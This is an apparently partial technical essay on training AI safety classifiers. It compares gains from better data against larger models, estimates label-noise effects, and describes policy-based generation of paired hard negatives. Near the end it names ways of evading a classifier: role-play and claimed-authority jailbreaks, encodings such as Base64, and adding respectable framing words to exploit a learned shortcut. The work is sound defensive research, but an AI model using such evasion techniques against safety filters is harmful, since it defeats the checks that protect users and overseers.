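*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, has the same gap. A 110-million-parameter model trained on thousands of labelled examples beats a prompted 685-billion-parameter model, and the guide concludes that fine-tuning "overwhelmingly dominates" scale. But its large models worked from a general-purpose prompt, so the plot of score against size mostly shows which models were trained for the task. The practical advice still holds. A team that already has good labels shouldn't expect a bigger prompted model to replace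 them.

### The two-by-two grid

The smallest experiment that separates data from size needs four models:

1. Pick a small and a large base model from one family, with the same pretraining recipe.
2. Pick two training sets, such as the current one ("old") and an improved one ("new").
3. Fine-tune each base model on each dataset, with the same loss function and output layer. Search for a good learning rate at each size, because settings tuned on the small model can hold back the large one.
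4. Set all four thresholds by the same rule and score the models on the same test.

Write F(size, data) for the score. The effects are then simple differences:

size effect with old data = F(large, old) − F(small, old)

size effect with new data = F(large, new) − F(small, new)

data effect at the small size = F(small, new) − F(small, old)

interaction = size effect with new data − size effect with old data

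A negative interaction means that better data and a larger model partly substitute for each other, so a team that improves its data has less reason to use a larger model. A positive interaction means that the larger model benefits more from the new data than the smaller one does. If the interaction is near zero, each change helps about as much with the other as without it.

Training runs on identical data also score differently if their random seeds differ. Suppose the team trains n models per cell and the scores within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error is σ√(2/n) for a size or data effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. With σ = 1.5 points and four seeds, these are 1.1 and 1.5 points, so an interaction smaller than about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

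### The grid for UniGuard on DynaBench

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports enough numbers to fill such a grid. The paper notes that classifiers trained on prompts and responses often fail when the same harm appears in another format. For example, a plan to leak protected data might appear as a direct request, a tool call deep in an AI agent's log, or a disclosure by one agent among several.

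They selected 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets, balancing them for clarity and difficulty. A language model with its refusals removed then rewrote the cases as conversations, single-agent traces (logs of an agent's actions and tool results) and multi-agent traces. Together with the original prompts and responses, these made 8,482 examples in five formats. They then fine-tuned the 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3Guard further on these examples. Below, "old data" means Qwen3Guard as released, and "new data" means the same classifier after this extra training.

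DynaBench is a test of 543 conversations, each paired with a written policy that the chatbot should follow, such as a rule against offering discounts. It comes from Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*. The F1 scores are:

| | 0.6B | 4B | Size effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 56.67 | 70.41 | +13.74 |
| New data | 74.93 | 74.74 | −0.19 |
| Data effect | +18.26 | +4.33 | |

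The interaction is −13.93, meaning that the gain from a larger model is 13.93 points smaller with the new data. With the old data, a model nearly seven times larger scores almost 14 points higher than the small one. With the new data, neither that model nor the 8B version, which scores 75.00, beats the small one. A team that tested size only on its old data would have chosen a larger model that the new examples make unnecessary.

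That reading depends heavily on the old-data scores. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran the 4B Qwen3Guard on the same 543 conversations. It flagged fewer than 2% of the violations, so its F1 was only 3.66. The 8B version scored 4.40, and in this set-up going from 4B to 8B on the old data therefore gains almost nothing. The two teams evidently prompted the model differently. Feng and colleagues supplied each policy as context but left Qwen3Guard's fixed harm categories in place.

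The flat new-data row doesn't have that problem, but each cell is a single score. On 543 examples, sampling alone gives each score a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so a larger model could still help modestly.

### ATBench and PolicyGuardBench

Pham and colleagues also tested on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 long agent traces. PolicyGuardBench, from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025), pairs a web agent's actions with a rule, such as not clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step.

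| | ATBench 0.6B | ATBench 4B | PolicyGuardBench 0.6B | PolicyGuardBench 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 9.83 | 8.28 | 4.26 | 8.02 |
| New data | 66.40 | 67.05 | 64.78 | 65.80 |

The data effects are between 57 and 61 points, and no size effect reaches 4. On its face, this strongly favors better data over a larger model.

Most of UniGuard's gain in F1 could come from a change of threshold. ATBench has 497 unsafe traces and 503 safe ones, so a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.40 (2 × 0.497 / 1.497, as a percentage), which matches the 0.6B UniGuard's score to two decimal places. The old classifiers score so low because they flag almost nothing. Li and colleagues measured a recall of 0.4% for the Qwen3Guard they tested. Setting its threshold to zero, so that it flags everything, would gain as much F1 as UniGuard's training did.

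UniGuard may well do better than a classifier that flags every trace. Its F1 was 74.95 on the 73% of ATBench traces where its confidence passed a set threshold, so its confidence seems somewhat informative. But all three model sizes score within a point of what flagging everything would score, so these scores can't show whether size matters. Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate would show this.

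On PolicyGuardBench, flagging everything scores about 59.5 if the test portion has the same mix as the whole set. UniGuard beats that by 5 points at 0.6B and 6 at 4B, which is a real improvement but much smaller than a 60-point gain. On DynaBench, flagging everything scores 65.9. UniGuard's 74.93 is clearly above that, while the old 0.6B classifier's 56.67 is below it.

Another experiment in the same paper compares data and size more fairly, using the same training method throughout. Pham and colleagues added examples built from PolicyGuardBench's own training set to the 0.6B model's data. This raised F1 on that benchmark by 5.5 points, while moving to a 4B model without the extra examples raised it by 1.0. However, the added examples come from the same source as the test, and they improved results on ATBench and DynaBench by less than half a point.

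### What removing each format cost

To see which of the new examples mattered, Pham and colleagues retrained the 0.6B model without each format in turn. The last three columns show the change in F1:

| Format removed | Examples | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Responses | 496 | −0.39 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Conversations | 1,000 | −0.08 | −0.34 | −0.14 |
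| Single-agent traces | 3,992 | −4.05 | −4.33 | −1.13 |
| Multi-agent traces | 1,994 | −3.27 | −1.55 | −1.15 |

Agent traces seem to matter most, which makes sense because Qwen3Guard had already learned from plenty of prompts and responses. But single-agent traces are 47% of the examples, so removing them nearly halves the dataset as well as dropping a format. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of those two changes. Retraining on the same number of examples each time would have done so.

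### The training method changed too

A more serious confound in the grid is that Qwen3Guard generates its verdict as text, while UniGuard has a new classification head. UniGuard's training also adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss.

The contrastive term uses the fact that each case appears in several formats. The model turns example i into a vector zᵢ, and for every other version p of the same case with the same label, the loss is

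L = −log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ) ]

where a runs over the other examples in the batch and τ, here 0.07, controls how sharply the loss separates them. Lowering it pulls the versions of one case together and pushes other cases away. The calibration term penalises the model for being more confident, or less, than its record on the other versions of the case justifies, and it punishes overconfidence harder.

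| 0.6B model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| New data, cross-entropy only | 46.67 | 55.02 | 65.50 |
| New data, calibration term added | 42.58 | 37.61 | 64.42 |
| New data, contrastive term added | 65.99 | 66.82 | 74.77 |
| New data, both terms added | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |

Removing the contrastive term from the full method lowers F1 by 20.5 points on average. This drop somewhat overstates the term's value, because the calibration term hurts performance when used without it. Adding the contrastive term to plain cross-entropy training raises F1 by 13.5 points.

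On DynaBench, about half of the 18.26-point "data effect" comes from the new examples and the new head (8.83 points), and the rest comes from the extra loss terms (9.43 points). Without those loss terms, the 0.6B model scores 65.50, 5 points below the old 4B model. The comparison lacks a 4B model trained on the new data with cross-entropy alone, so we can't tell whether the new data or the new loss makes the larger model unnecessary.

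It would be unfair to attribute all of those 9 points to the loss, because the contrastive term needs several versions of each case and a team with only the old data couldn't have used it. But a team that copies the dataset and trains in the ordinary way should expect about half the gain.

### Other classifiers on DynaBench

Size does help in other experiments on the same benchmark. Feng and colleagues started from the same three Qwen3Guard models as UniGuard and fine-tuned each on the same 10,939 examples. Hoover and colleagues used one recipe for three sizes of Qwen3.

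| Classifier | Smallest | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGuard | 74.93 (0.6B) | 74.74 | 75.00 |
| AdaGuard | 60.71 (0.6B) | 71.82 | 76.05 |
| DynaGuard | 65.2 (1.7B) | 72.0 | 73.1 |

AdaGuard's smallest version scores below a classifier that flags everything, and its accuracy of 51.4% is close to random guessing. Its task is harder than UniGuard's because it has to write an explanation and list every rule the agent broke, from policies of up to 100 rules, while UniGuard only chooses between safe and unsafe. A small model may be able to make that choice but not produce the longer answer.

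AdaGuard's results also suggest that size helps more on unfamiliar text. On its own test set, which resembles its training data, going from 0.6B to 4B adds 7.8 points and going from 4B to 8B adds 0.1. On DynaBench, the same increases in size add 11.1 and 4.2 points.

Hoover and colleagues ran a better-controlled data experiment than UniGuard's. They kept the model at 4B and the recipe at 40,000 fine-tuning examples plus a stage of reinforcement learning, and changed only where the examples came from. F1 on DynaBench was 33.3 with ordinary safety data and 75.4 with DynaBench's own training data. That 42-point gain is much larger than the 8-point gap between the 1.7B and 8B versions of DynaGuard. But the same change lowered F1 on WildGuard, a conventional safety test, from 79.6 to 68.0. The data effect depends largely on how closely the training set matches the test, so a team should measure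 it on its own traffic.

### Learning curves

A team can find out whether more of the same data would help by training the model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the examples, and plotting the error each time. If this learning curve is still falling when all the examples are used, more labels should help. If it has gone flat, they won't, and the team needs a larger model, cleaner labels or a different kind of example. Drawing the curve for two model sizes narrows down the choice. If the larger model's curve flattens at a lower error, size was at least part of the limit.

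Many learning curves follow a power law with a floor:

error = a × D^(−β) + b

where D is the number of training examples. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) fits one to models trained on labelled reviews, with ten training runs at each data size. With the variance of the errors as the measure, a is 11.06, β is 0.318 and b is 2.17. At 5,000 reviews the formula gives 2.91, and three quarters of that is floor. Doubling the data would lower it to 2.76, an improvement of 5%. However many reviews the team adds, that model won't get below 2.17.

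Results from very small subsets can be misleading. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes a "pre-power" phase in fine-tuning, before the loss follows a power law. A curve that looks flat at a few hundred examples may still be in that phase.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses one law to describe how label count and language model size affect the error of safety probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals. The experiment used seven Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. With a million labels, each doubling of model size lowered the error by about 14%. With few labels, every model was near chance. The 0.5B model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from its starting error to its floor, while the 72B model needed 240.

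Under that law, a larger model needs fewer labels and also reaches a lower error. The law predicts about a third fewer errors at 4B than at 0.6B once labels are plentiful. UniGuard's flat results on DynaBench don't fit this prediction, possibly because probes leave the language model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning may let a small model catch up in a way that a probe can't.

### How much data replaces a larger model

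Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a law that lets a team work out an exchange rate. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation and found that

L(N, D) = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of fine-tuning examples. A, α, β and E are constants fitted for each task. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

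Multiplying the model's size by k divides the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by k^α. Multiplying the data by m divides it by m^β. The two changes are worth the same when m^β = k^α, so

m = k^(α/β)

These are the exponents that Zhang and colleagues found when they trained all of the model's weights, with the exchange rates that follow from them:

| Task | α | β | Data to match 2× size | Data to match 4× size |
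|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11× | 122× |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.4× | 29× |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.087 | 6.8× | 46× |

For a safety classifier, the exponents are only illustrative. If the English–Chinese ones applied, a team with a 1B model and 10,000 examples would need about 290,000 examples to match a 4B model trained on the original 10,000. The amount of data needed is also very sensitive to β. With LoRA, matching a doubling in model size takes from 13 times as much data for summarisation to about 5,400 times as much for English–Chinese, where β is only 0.025 and extra data did almost nothing over the range of data sizes tested.

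The calculations also assume that data can always replace size. In this law the error floor, E, is the same for every model, so a small model with enough examples eventually matches a large one. In the law for safety probes, each size has its own floor, so past a certain point no number of labels lets a small model catch up. Zhang and colleagues compared their formula with one that gives each size its own floor. Theirs predicted held-out results a little better on the two translation tasks and a little worse on summarisation. This is weak evidence for a shared floor, and the whole exchange rate between data and size depends on that assumption.

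There are other reasons to doubt that the law carries over to safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues measured the average loss over every token of a translation or summary, while a classifier gives one verdict, and its F1 depends on a threshold as well as on the loss. When they trained all the weights, they used at least 100,000 examples, far more than UniGuard's 8,482. They also say the scaling depends heavily on the task, and they leave data quality to future work.

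The quality and kind of data may matter most. D counts every example equally. Adding UniGuard's examples to the 1.19 million that Qwen3Guard was already trained on raises D by 0.7%. With β at 0.15, the law predicts that this will lower the reducible loss by about 0.1%. But in the experiment, those examples and a new classification head raised F1 on DynaBench by 8.8 points, even with the ordinary loss function.

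## Correcting labels and removing bad examples

A flat learning curve can mean that wrong labels are limiting the classifier. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Zhu, Wang and colleagues checked 11 datasets used to train language models to be harmless, built from collections such as Jigsaw's Civil Comments and Anthropic's red-teaming conversations. They found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of the labels, and models trained on the corrected data did better.

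How much a team gains from fixing its labels depends mostly on whether the wrong labels are random or follow a pattern, so the team can't estimate the gain from the error rate alone.

### Where wrong labels come from

Public datasets follow different safety policies, so merging them produces contradictory labels. For example, an AI agent that deletes emails without permission breaks an agent-safety policy, but a policy written for chatbots may have no rule about it. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined parts of nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. Similar violations had different names in different datasets, and some datasets recorded only "safe" or "unsafe". Mo and colleagues reduced the categories to 15 and then relabelled all 32,460 samples, because translating the old labels would have added errors.

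People who follow the same policy also disagree. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) used 12 trained annotators to label NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset. They collected at least three labels per conversation and audited 10–15% of each batch, but agreement was only about 74%. Annotators could mark ambiguous content "Needs Caution", a middle label like Qwen3Guard's "controversial".

Language models that label data also make mistakes. Each model's labels reflect its developer's safety training, so it may repeat the same mistake thousands of times on borderline content.

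A label can also be correct for the annotators' task but wrong for the classifier's. The Aegis 2.0 annotators judged whole conversations, so a chatbot's refusal could carry the label "unsafe" because of the request before it.

### Why random flips mostly average out

A set of 200 training prompts about weapons might include 40 with the wrong label. These errors could be random, or they could come from annotators marking every question about gun law as unsafe.

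| Prompts | True label | Labelled unsafe, random errors | Labelled unsafe, systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests for building instructions | Unsafe | 80 | 100 |
| 60 questions about weapons in history | Safe | 12 | 0 |
| 40 questions about gun law | Safe | 8 | 40 |

If the model can tell the three groups apart, cross-entropy loss is lowest when its score for each group equals the share of unsafe labels in that group. With random errors, the scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies all 200 prompts correctly. With the systematic error, the scores are 1, 0 and 1, and the classifier flags every question about gun law. More data from the same annotators won't fix this, and neither will a larger model, which can learn the wrong rule just as well.

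More generally, let p be the true probability that an input is unsafe, and suppose that a share η of all labels flips at random. The classifier then learns

q = η + (1 − 2η) × p

As long as η is below 0.5, q crosses 0.5 where p does, so the decision boundary doesn't move. But the scores move closer together. At η = 0.3, an input with p = 0.99 scores about 0.70, and a product with a threshold of 0.9 would flag nothing until its team lowered the threshold.

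Errors that affect only one class do move the boundary. If annotators miss 30% of unsafe inputs but never mark a safe one as unsafe, the classifier learns q = 0.7p, which reaches 0.5 only when p is about 0.71. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 corrects this. Changing the threshold can't correct the gun-law error, because the gun-law questions now score as high as the requests for building instructions.

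Random errors also need enough examples to average out. If each label has a 30% chance of being flipped, a category with only five examples has a 16% chance that most of its labels are wrong. Random errors also make each label less informative. For borderline inputs, n labels with a flip rate of η are roughly as informative as (1 − 2η)² × n clean ones, or about a sixth as many when the flip rate is 30%.

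### LeanGuard with up to 30% of its labels flipped

Na measured how much random label flips degrade LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Its training set has 127,465 conversations, each with three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model complied. Na flipped labels independently at a fixed rate, trained for one pass over the data and measured the average F1 on public benchmarks. Na repeated the test on T5-base, which has 220 million parameters.

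| Labels flipped | LeanGuard F1 | T5-base F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard loses about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped. This fits the rule of thumb above, which treats 127,465 conversations with 30% of labels flipped as worth about 20,000 clean ones. For comparison, LeanGuard scored 81.43 when trained on a clean quarter of the corpus, or about 32,000 conversations. Each noise level had only one training run. Three clean runs had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the overall decline is clear, but the size of each step is less certain.

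T5-base loses almost twice as much. It is smaller, but it also has a different architecture and outputs its classification as text, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models tolerate noise better.

At LeanGuard's rate, errors in 6.16% of labels would lower F1 by about half a point if they were random. A team with labels like that has little reason to search for scattered errors. But symmetric noise is as likely to mislabel a blatant request for bomb-making instructions as a borderline joke, while real annotators make most of their mistakes on particular topics or near the boundary. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how much those mistakes hurt a classifier. It also reports only F1, not recall at a low false-positive rate.

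### GuardZoo: agreement among three labelling models

Mo and colleagues relabelled GuardZoo in two phases. First, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each labelled every sample as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, named the categories. All three agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 samples (62%), and the team kept those labels. Human annotators then labelled the other 12,327, using written definitions and standard examples.

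Requiring all three models to agree is very good at catching independent mistakes, but it misses mistakes that all three share. If each model gives the right verdict 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, only about one unanimous verdict in 700 is wrong. If the models also have a shared blind spot that makes all three wrong on 5% of samples, almost 7% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, and no human reviews them. A team that copies the method should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous labels.

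Fine-tuning on GuardZoo nearly closed the gap between small and large classifiers. These are their accuracies on its test portion:

| Classifier | As released | Fine-tuned on GuardZoo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 66.5% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 68.1% | 88.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 63.7% | 88.6% |

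Larger models are still better at naming the category, at least in Qwen3Guard, where the 4B version has a macro F1 of 69.9% and the 0.6B version has 62.7%.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the repaired labels, because fine-tuning also taught the classifiers GuardZoo's policy and showed them new examples. There is no comparison with a classifier trained on the same samples with their original labels.

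The test samples also come from the same sources as the training data. Mo and colleagues held out two other sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. The fine-tuned 4B Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 46.4% on these, down from 91.4% on the test samples. A different share of unsafe samples in the held-out sources may explain part of that drop. The held-out results include no fine-tuned classifier with fewer than 4 billion parameters, so they don't show whether smaller classifiers match larger ones on unfamiliar text.

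### Aegis 2.0: repairing a systematic error

Ghosh and colleagues give a cleaner measurement. They wanted a classifier that judges responses separately from prompts, but their human labels covered whole conversations. If most annotators had called a conversation safe, its response kept that label. If most had called it unsafe, a "jury" of three language models (Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B) judged the response alone, and the majority verdict became its label. Refusals previously labeled "unsafe" could then be relabeled "safe".

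They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with the jury's labels and with the original conversation labels. The scores are F1, averaged over three runs:

| Test | Conversation labels | Jury labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, OpenAI moderation set | 0.793 | 0.789 |
| Prompts, WildGuardTest | 0.787 | 0.816 |
| Responses, WildGuardTest | 0.511 | 0.753 |
| Responses, XSTest | 0.521 | 0.789 |
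| Average | 0.653 | 0.787 |

The gain averages 25.5 points on responses and about one point on prompts, which the jury did not relabel. Randomly flipping 30% of LeanGuard's labels lowered its score by 2.5 points. The two experiments use different models and tests, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a consistent mistake about refusals evidently did far more harm than many random ones. I expect a larger model trained on the conversation labels would make the same mistake.

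The gain may be somewhat inflated. Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury's members and instructions by how well their verdicts matched WildGuard's, and both response tests use the kind of data WildGuard was trained on. Part of the improvement could come from adopting WildGuard's policy.

### Confident learning

A team with one set of labels and no jury can use its own classifier to look for errors. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in 2021, goes roughly like this:

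1. Split the training set into five parts, train on four and score the fifth. Repeat until every example has a score from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the model's confidence in that class over the examples that carry its label. That average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an example if the model's confidence in the opposite class reaches that class's threshold.
4. Count the flags in each direction to estimate how often annotators mistake safe for unsafe and the reverse, then review or remove the most suspicious examples.

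If examples labelled unsafe score 0.8 on average, the method flags a prompt labelled safe that scores 0.85. It does not flag one that scores 0.6, even though the model would classify it as unsafe, because 0.6 is low for an unsafe prompt. The method therefore flags fewer examples than a plain search for disagreements between labels and predictions, such as the one Markov and colleagues ran at OpenAI.

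Confident learning works best on scattered errors, which LeanGuard's results suggest do little harm. If annotators have marked every question about gun law as unsafe, all five models learn that rule, so their predictions match the labels and no errors are flagged. To find errors like these, someone has to read the examples topic by topic and check them against the policy.

### Influence-based selection in AgentDoG 1.5

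Some correctly labeled examples teach a classifier little, or teach it the wrong thing. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a method for keeping only the most useful examples. The lab's classifier judges traces of AI agents, and the lab used the method to cut its pool of synthetic traces to about 1,000.

The method starts from a small set of target cases, each with a right verdict and a wrong one. For every verdict it computes the gradient g, which describes how the loss changes as each of the model's weights changes. These gradients combine into one direction:

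G = average over target cases of π × (g for the right verdict − g for the wrong verdict)

Here π is the share of probability that the model already gives to the right verdict. Each training example z then gets the score

s(z) = g(z) · G

A high score means that a training step on z makes the right verdicts more likely relative to the wrong ones. The lab keeps the highest-scoring examples. Because of the weight π, a target case where the model gives the right verdict a 90% probability counts nine times as much as one where it gives 10%. This makes the selection less sensitive to noisy targets, but it also means that the hardest cases for the model have the least influence.

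On ATBench, training raised accuracy from 48.6% to 60.3% for the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, from 59.1% to 69.0% for the 2B model, and from 45.9% to 72.4% for the 4B model. The lab didn't report results for a classifier trained on the full pool, so the effect of selecting examples is unknown. GPT-5.4 also wrote a rationale for each training example, and these rationales could account for much of the gain. Model size still mattered, since the 4B model scored 12 points higher than the 0.8B model after training on the same thousand purified examples.

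The same report does include a before-and-after test of a simpler filter. The lab was training a 4B agent to behave safely, and it used AgentDoG 1.5 to check whether each of 32,787 synthetic examples showed the agent handling the risk correctly. Dropping the roughly 12% that failed lowered the agent's harm score on the AgentHarm test from 31.9% to 20.3% and the success rate of attacks on another test from 34.7% to 23.8%. Its score on harmless AgentHarm tasks fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. This result is for an agent rather than a classifier, but the filter removed examples for a specific, checkable fault, which is a safer reason to remove them than a low usefulness score.

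### Google's expert labels

Google Research (2025) reported that better labels cut the training data for ad-safety classifiers by a factor of up to 10,000. According to the blogger joejoe1313's summary, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), that figure comes from production systems. In the experiments, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowd labels, a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The experts labelled in five or six rounds, concentrating on examples near the decision boundary, where the model struggled.

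Agreement between the 3.25-billion-parameter model and the experts rose by 55–65%, but a smaller model may not gain as much. A model trained on a few hundred borderline cases relies heavily on what it learned in pretraining, and a smaller model may have learned less. If so, better labels would increase the benefit of using a larger model, which is the opposite of what UniGuard's results on DynaBench suggest.

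The experiment also changed who labelled, which examples they labelled and how many, all at once. A team that hired experts to relabel a random sample might therefore not get the same result.

### When removing suspected errors didn't help

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, September 2026) tested deleting suspicious examples, though in a field well outside language-model safety. The study used 870,514 apps labelled "removed" or "stable". The label records only whether an app had disappeared between two checks, so a game that its developer lost interest in and withdrew gets the same label as a spam app that Google removed.

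They searched for wrong labels with three detectors. One flags apps that look unusual among those with the same label. Another flags apps whose nearest neighbours mostly have the opposite label, and the third flags apps for which a model trained on other apps predicts the opposite label. They deleted the flagged apps from the training set, retrained and measured AUC (another name for AUROC):

| Apps deleted from training | Number | AUC |
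|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 |
| Unusual for their label | 30,430 | 0.7882 |
| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | 0.7852 |
| Model disagrees | 185,451 | 0.7681 |
| Flagged by all three | 5,288 | 0.7899 |
| Flagged by at least one | 275,254 | 0.7690 |

None of the deletions helped, and flipping the labels of the apps that all three detectors flagged made almost no difference. The study has no significance tests, but with 261,155 test apps, a drop of 0.02 is very unlikely to be due to chance, while a drop of 0.0009 could be.

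Dobles Montalvan and colleagues think that many flagged apps were difficult cases the model needed in order to place its boundary. Their baseline supports this. It reached an AUC of 0.7937 when trained on balanced subsets of only 100,000 apps, so losing a third of the data should matter less than which apps were removed. They also suggest that because the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, a model that learned the true rule would score lower. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations.

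It is also unclear how many of the flagged labels were wrong. A model trained only on apps that all three detectors had flagged scored an AUC of 0.25, far worse than guessing. The study takes this as a sign of systematic mislabelling, but two of the detectors pick apps precisely because their labels contradict the usual pattern, so a model trained on those apps will learn the pattern backwards even if every label is correct. Outside malware scanners provide better evidence. Among removals that the scanners confirmed by the strictest standard, the flagged apps appeared less than half as often as expected.

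Safety classifiers face the same risk with hard negatives. "How do I kill a Python process?" is safe, but a weak classifier may score it as unsafe, and a detector that looks for disagreement between labels and predictions will then flag the correct label. Deleting such prompts automatically would remove the examples that teach the classifier to avoid false positives. In Astroware's audit of HaloGuard, when the classifier scored a prompt labeled "safe" as unsafe, the label was nearly always right.

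It is safer to have people review the flagged examples and correct the labels that are wrong, as KDnuggets' *Fine-Tuning OpenAI Language Models with Noisily Labeled Data* (2023) did instead of filtering them out. To find out whether the review was worth the money, a team can train the same base model on four versions of its data:

- the original labels
- the flagged examples deleted
- an equal number of randomly chosen examples deleted
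- the flagged examples relabelled by people who can't see the classifier's verdict

All four versions need the same test set, with labels that people have checked independently. If deleting flagged examples hurts performance more than deleting random ones, the detector is finding useful hard cases. The difference in performance between the first and fourth versions shows the value of the corrections. Repeating those two versions with a larger base model completes the two-by-two comparison of label correction and model size.

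## Choosing and generating training examples

A classifier can learn the wrong rule even from correctly labeled examples. In a typical safety dataset, most prompts containing "kill" are threats or requests for help with violence, so the classifier can easily lower its loss by flagging the word. It then also flags a prompt from a sales manager who wants to "kill it in the market". Developers correct this by adding safe examples that use the same words. User logs rarely contain enough of them, so developers usually have a language model write them.

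### Why a classifier learns words, and how pairs stop it

Suppose 100 training prompts contain "kill" and 90 of them are unsafe. A model that uses only that word and gives every such prompt an unsafe probability of p = 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5. If we add 80 safe prompts that contain "kill", the word appears in 90 unsafe and 90 safe prompts. The best prediction from that word alone is then p = 0.5, so the model can get its loss on these prompts below 0.69 only by using other features of the prompts.

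Matched pairs do this more precisely. Here is one about arson:

- Unsafe: "Which accelerant should I use to burn down my neighbour's shed?"
- Safe: "Which accelerant did investigators find after my neighbour's shed burned down?"

The simplest text classifier learns one weight per word, adds up the weights and turns the sum into a probability. With cross-entropy loss, each example changes the weights of its words in proportion to y − p, the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) minus the predicted probability. Suppose both prompts score 0.9 because the model has learned to associate "accelerant" with unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompt raises the weights of its words by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 units, and the safe one lowers the weights of its words by 0.9. "Accelerant" is in both, so its weight falls by 0.8. The weights of the words in "should I use" each rise by 0.1, and the weight of "investigators" falls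 by 0.9. Shared words add the same amount to both sums, so only the words that differ can separate the two prompts. Modern classifiers read words in context, but training pushes them in the same direction.

*HaloGuard 1.0* traces the method to Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), who edited documents just enough to flip their labels. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited documents failed on the other set, which is a good reason to train on both.

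Pairing unsafe requests with similar safe ones can also create a new shortcut. If every safe version mentions investigators, courts or historians, the classifier may learn that those words mean "safe", and an attacker could then evade it by adding them. So the training set also needs unsafe requests with a respectable framing.

### How Astroware built HaloGuard's training data

HaloGuard applies pairing across Astroware's entire written safety policy. Astroware generates the examples from the policy, an approach it took from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The policy has 29 files on harmful subjects, such as violence and fraud, and 17 on ordinary ones, such as cooking and programming. The files are divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories.

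The fine division matters because only a narrow harmful request has an obvious safe counterpart. Each harmful subcategory comes with a list of the terms it shares with legitimate requests and a list of the legitimate requests most easily mistaken for it. For the subcategory on choosing an accelerant, the shared terms include "pour pattern" and "ignition point", and the similar legitimate requests include those for fire-investigation reports and advice on lighting campfires.

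Astroware then generated three groups of examples:

| Group | Records | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% | Teach the classifier what to flag |
| Harmless, close to a harmful subject | 602,769 | 47.9% | Prevent false flags on sensitive but legitimate requests |
| Harmless, general | 216,137 | 17.2% | Prevent false flags on everyday requests |

The two groups of harmless examples address different mistakes. A classifier can handle questions about forensic science well and still flag a cake recipe because of its odd formatting.

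For the linked hard negatives, a language model writes a harmful prompt and its harmless twin in a single call, so that they share topic, tone and vocabulary. The twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical, clinical or journalistic. The software will not build the dataset if any harmful subcategory lacks a twin. Astroware drew the final dataset from a pool that includes 231,231 paired records. Both prompts in a pair, with all their rewordings and translations, go into the same portion of the data, because otherwise a model could be trained on the harmful prompt and then tested on its twin.

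Language models tend to write longer and tidier prompts than real users do. To counter this, Astroware gives the generator a real prompt to imitate and asks for shorter text than needed, because the output usually runs long. It also puts some prompts into Base64, JSON or odd spacing (210,396 records in the pool) and wraps others in jailbreak tactics such as role-play or claimed authority (74,419 records). Harmful and harmless prompts get the same treatments, so the format doesn't predict the label.

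Harmful and harmless prompts also had to be balanced in each language. An early version translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier then flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. The released version translates both prompts in each pair into 46 languages.

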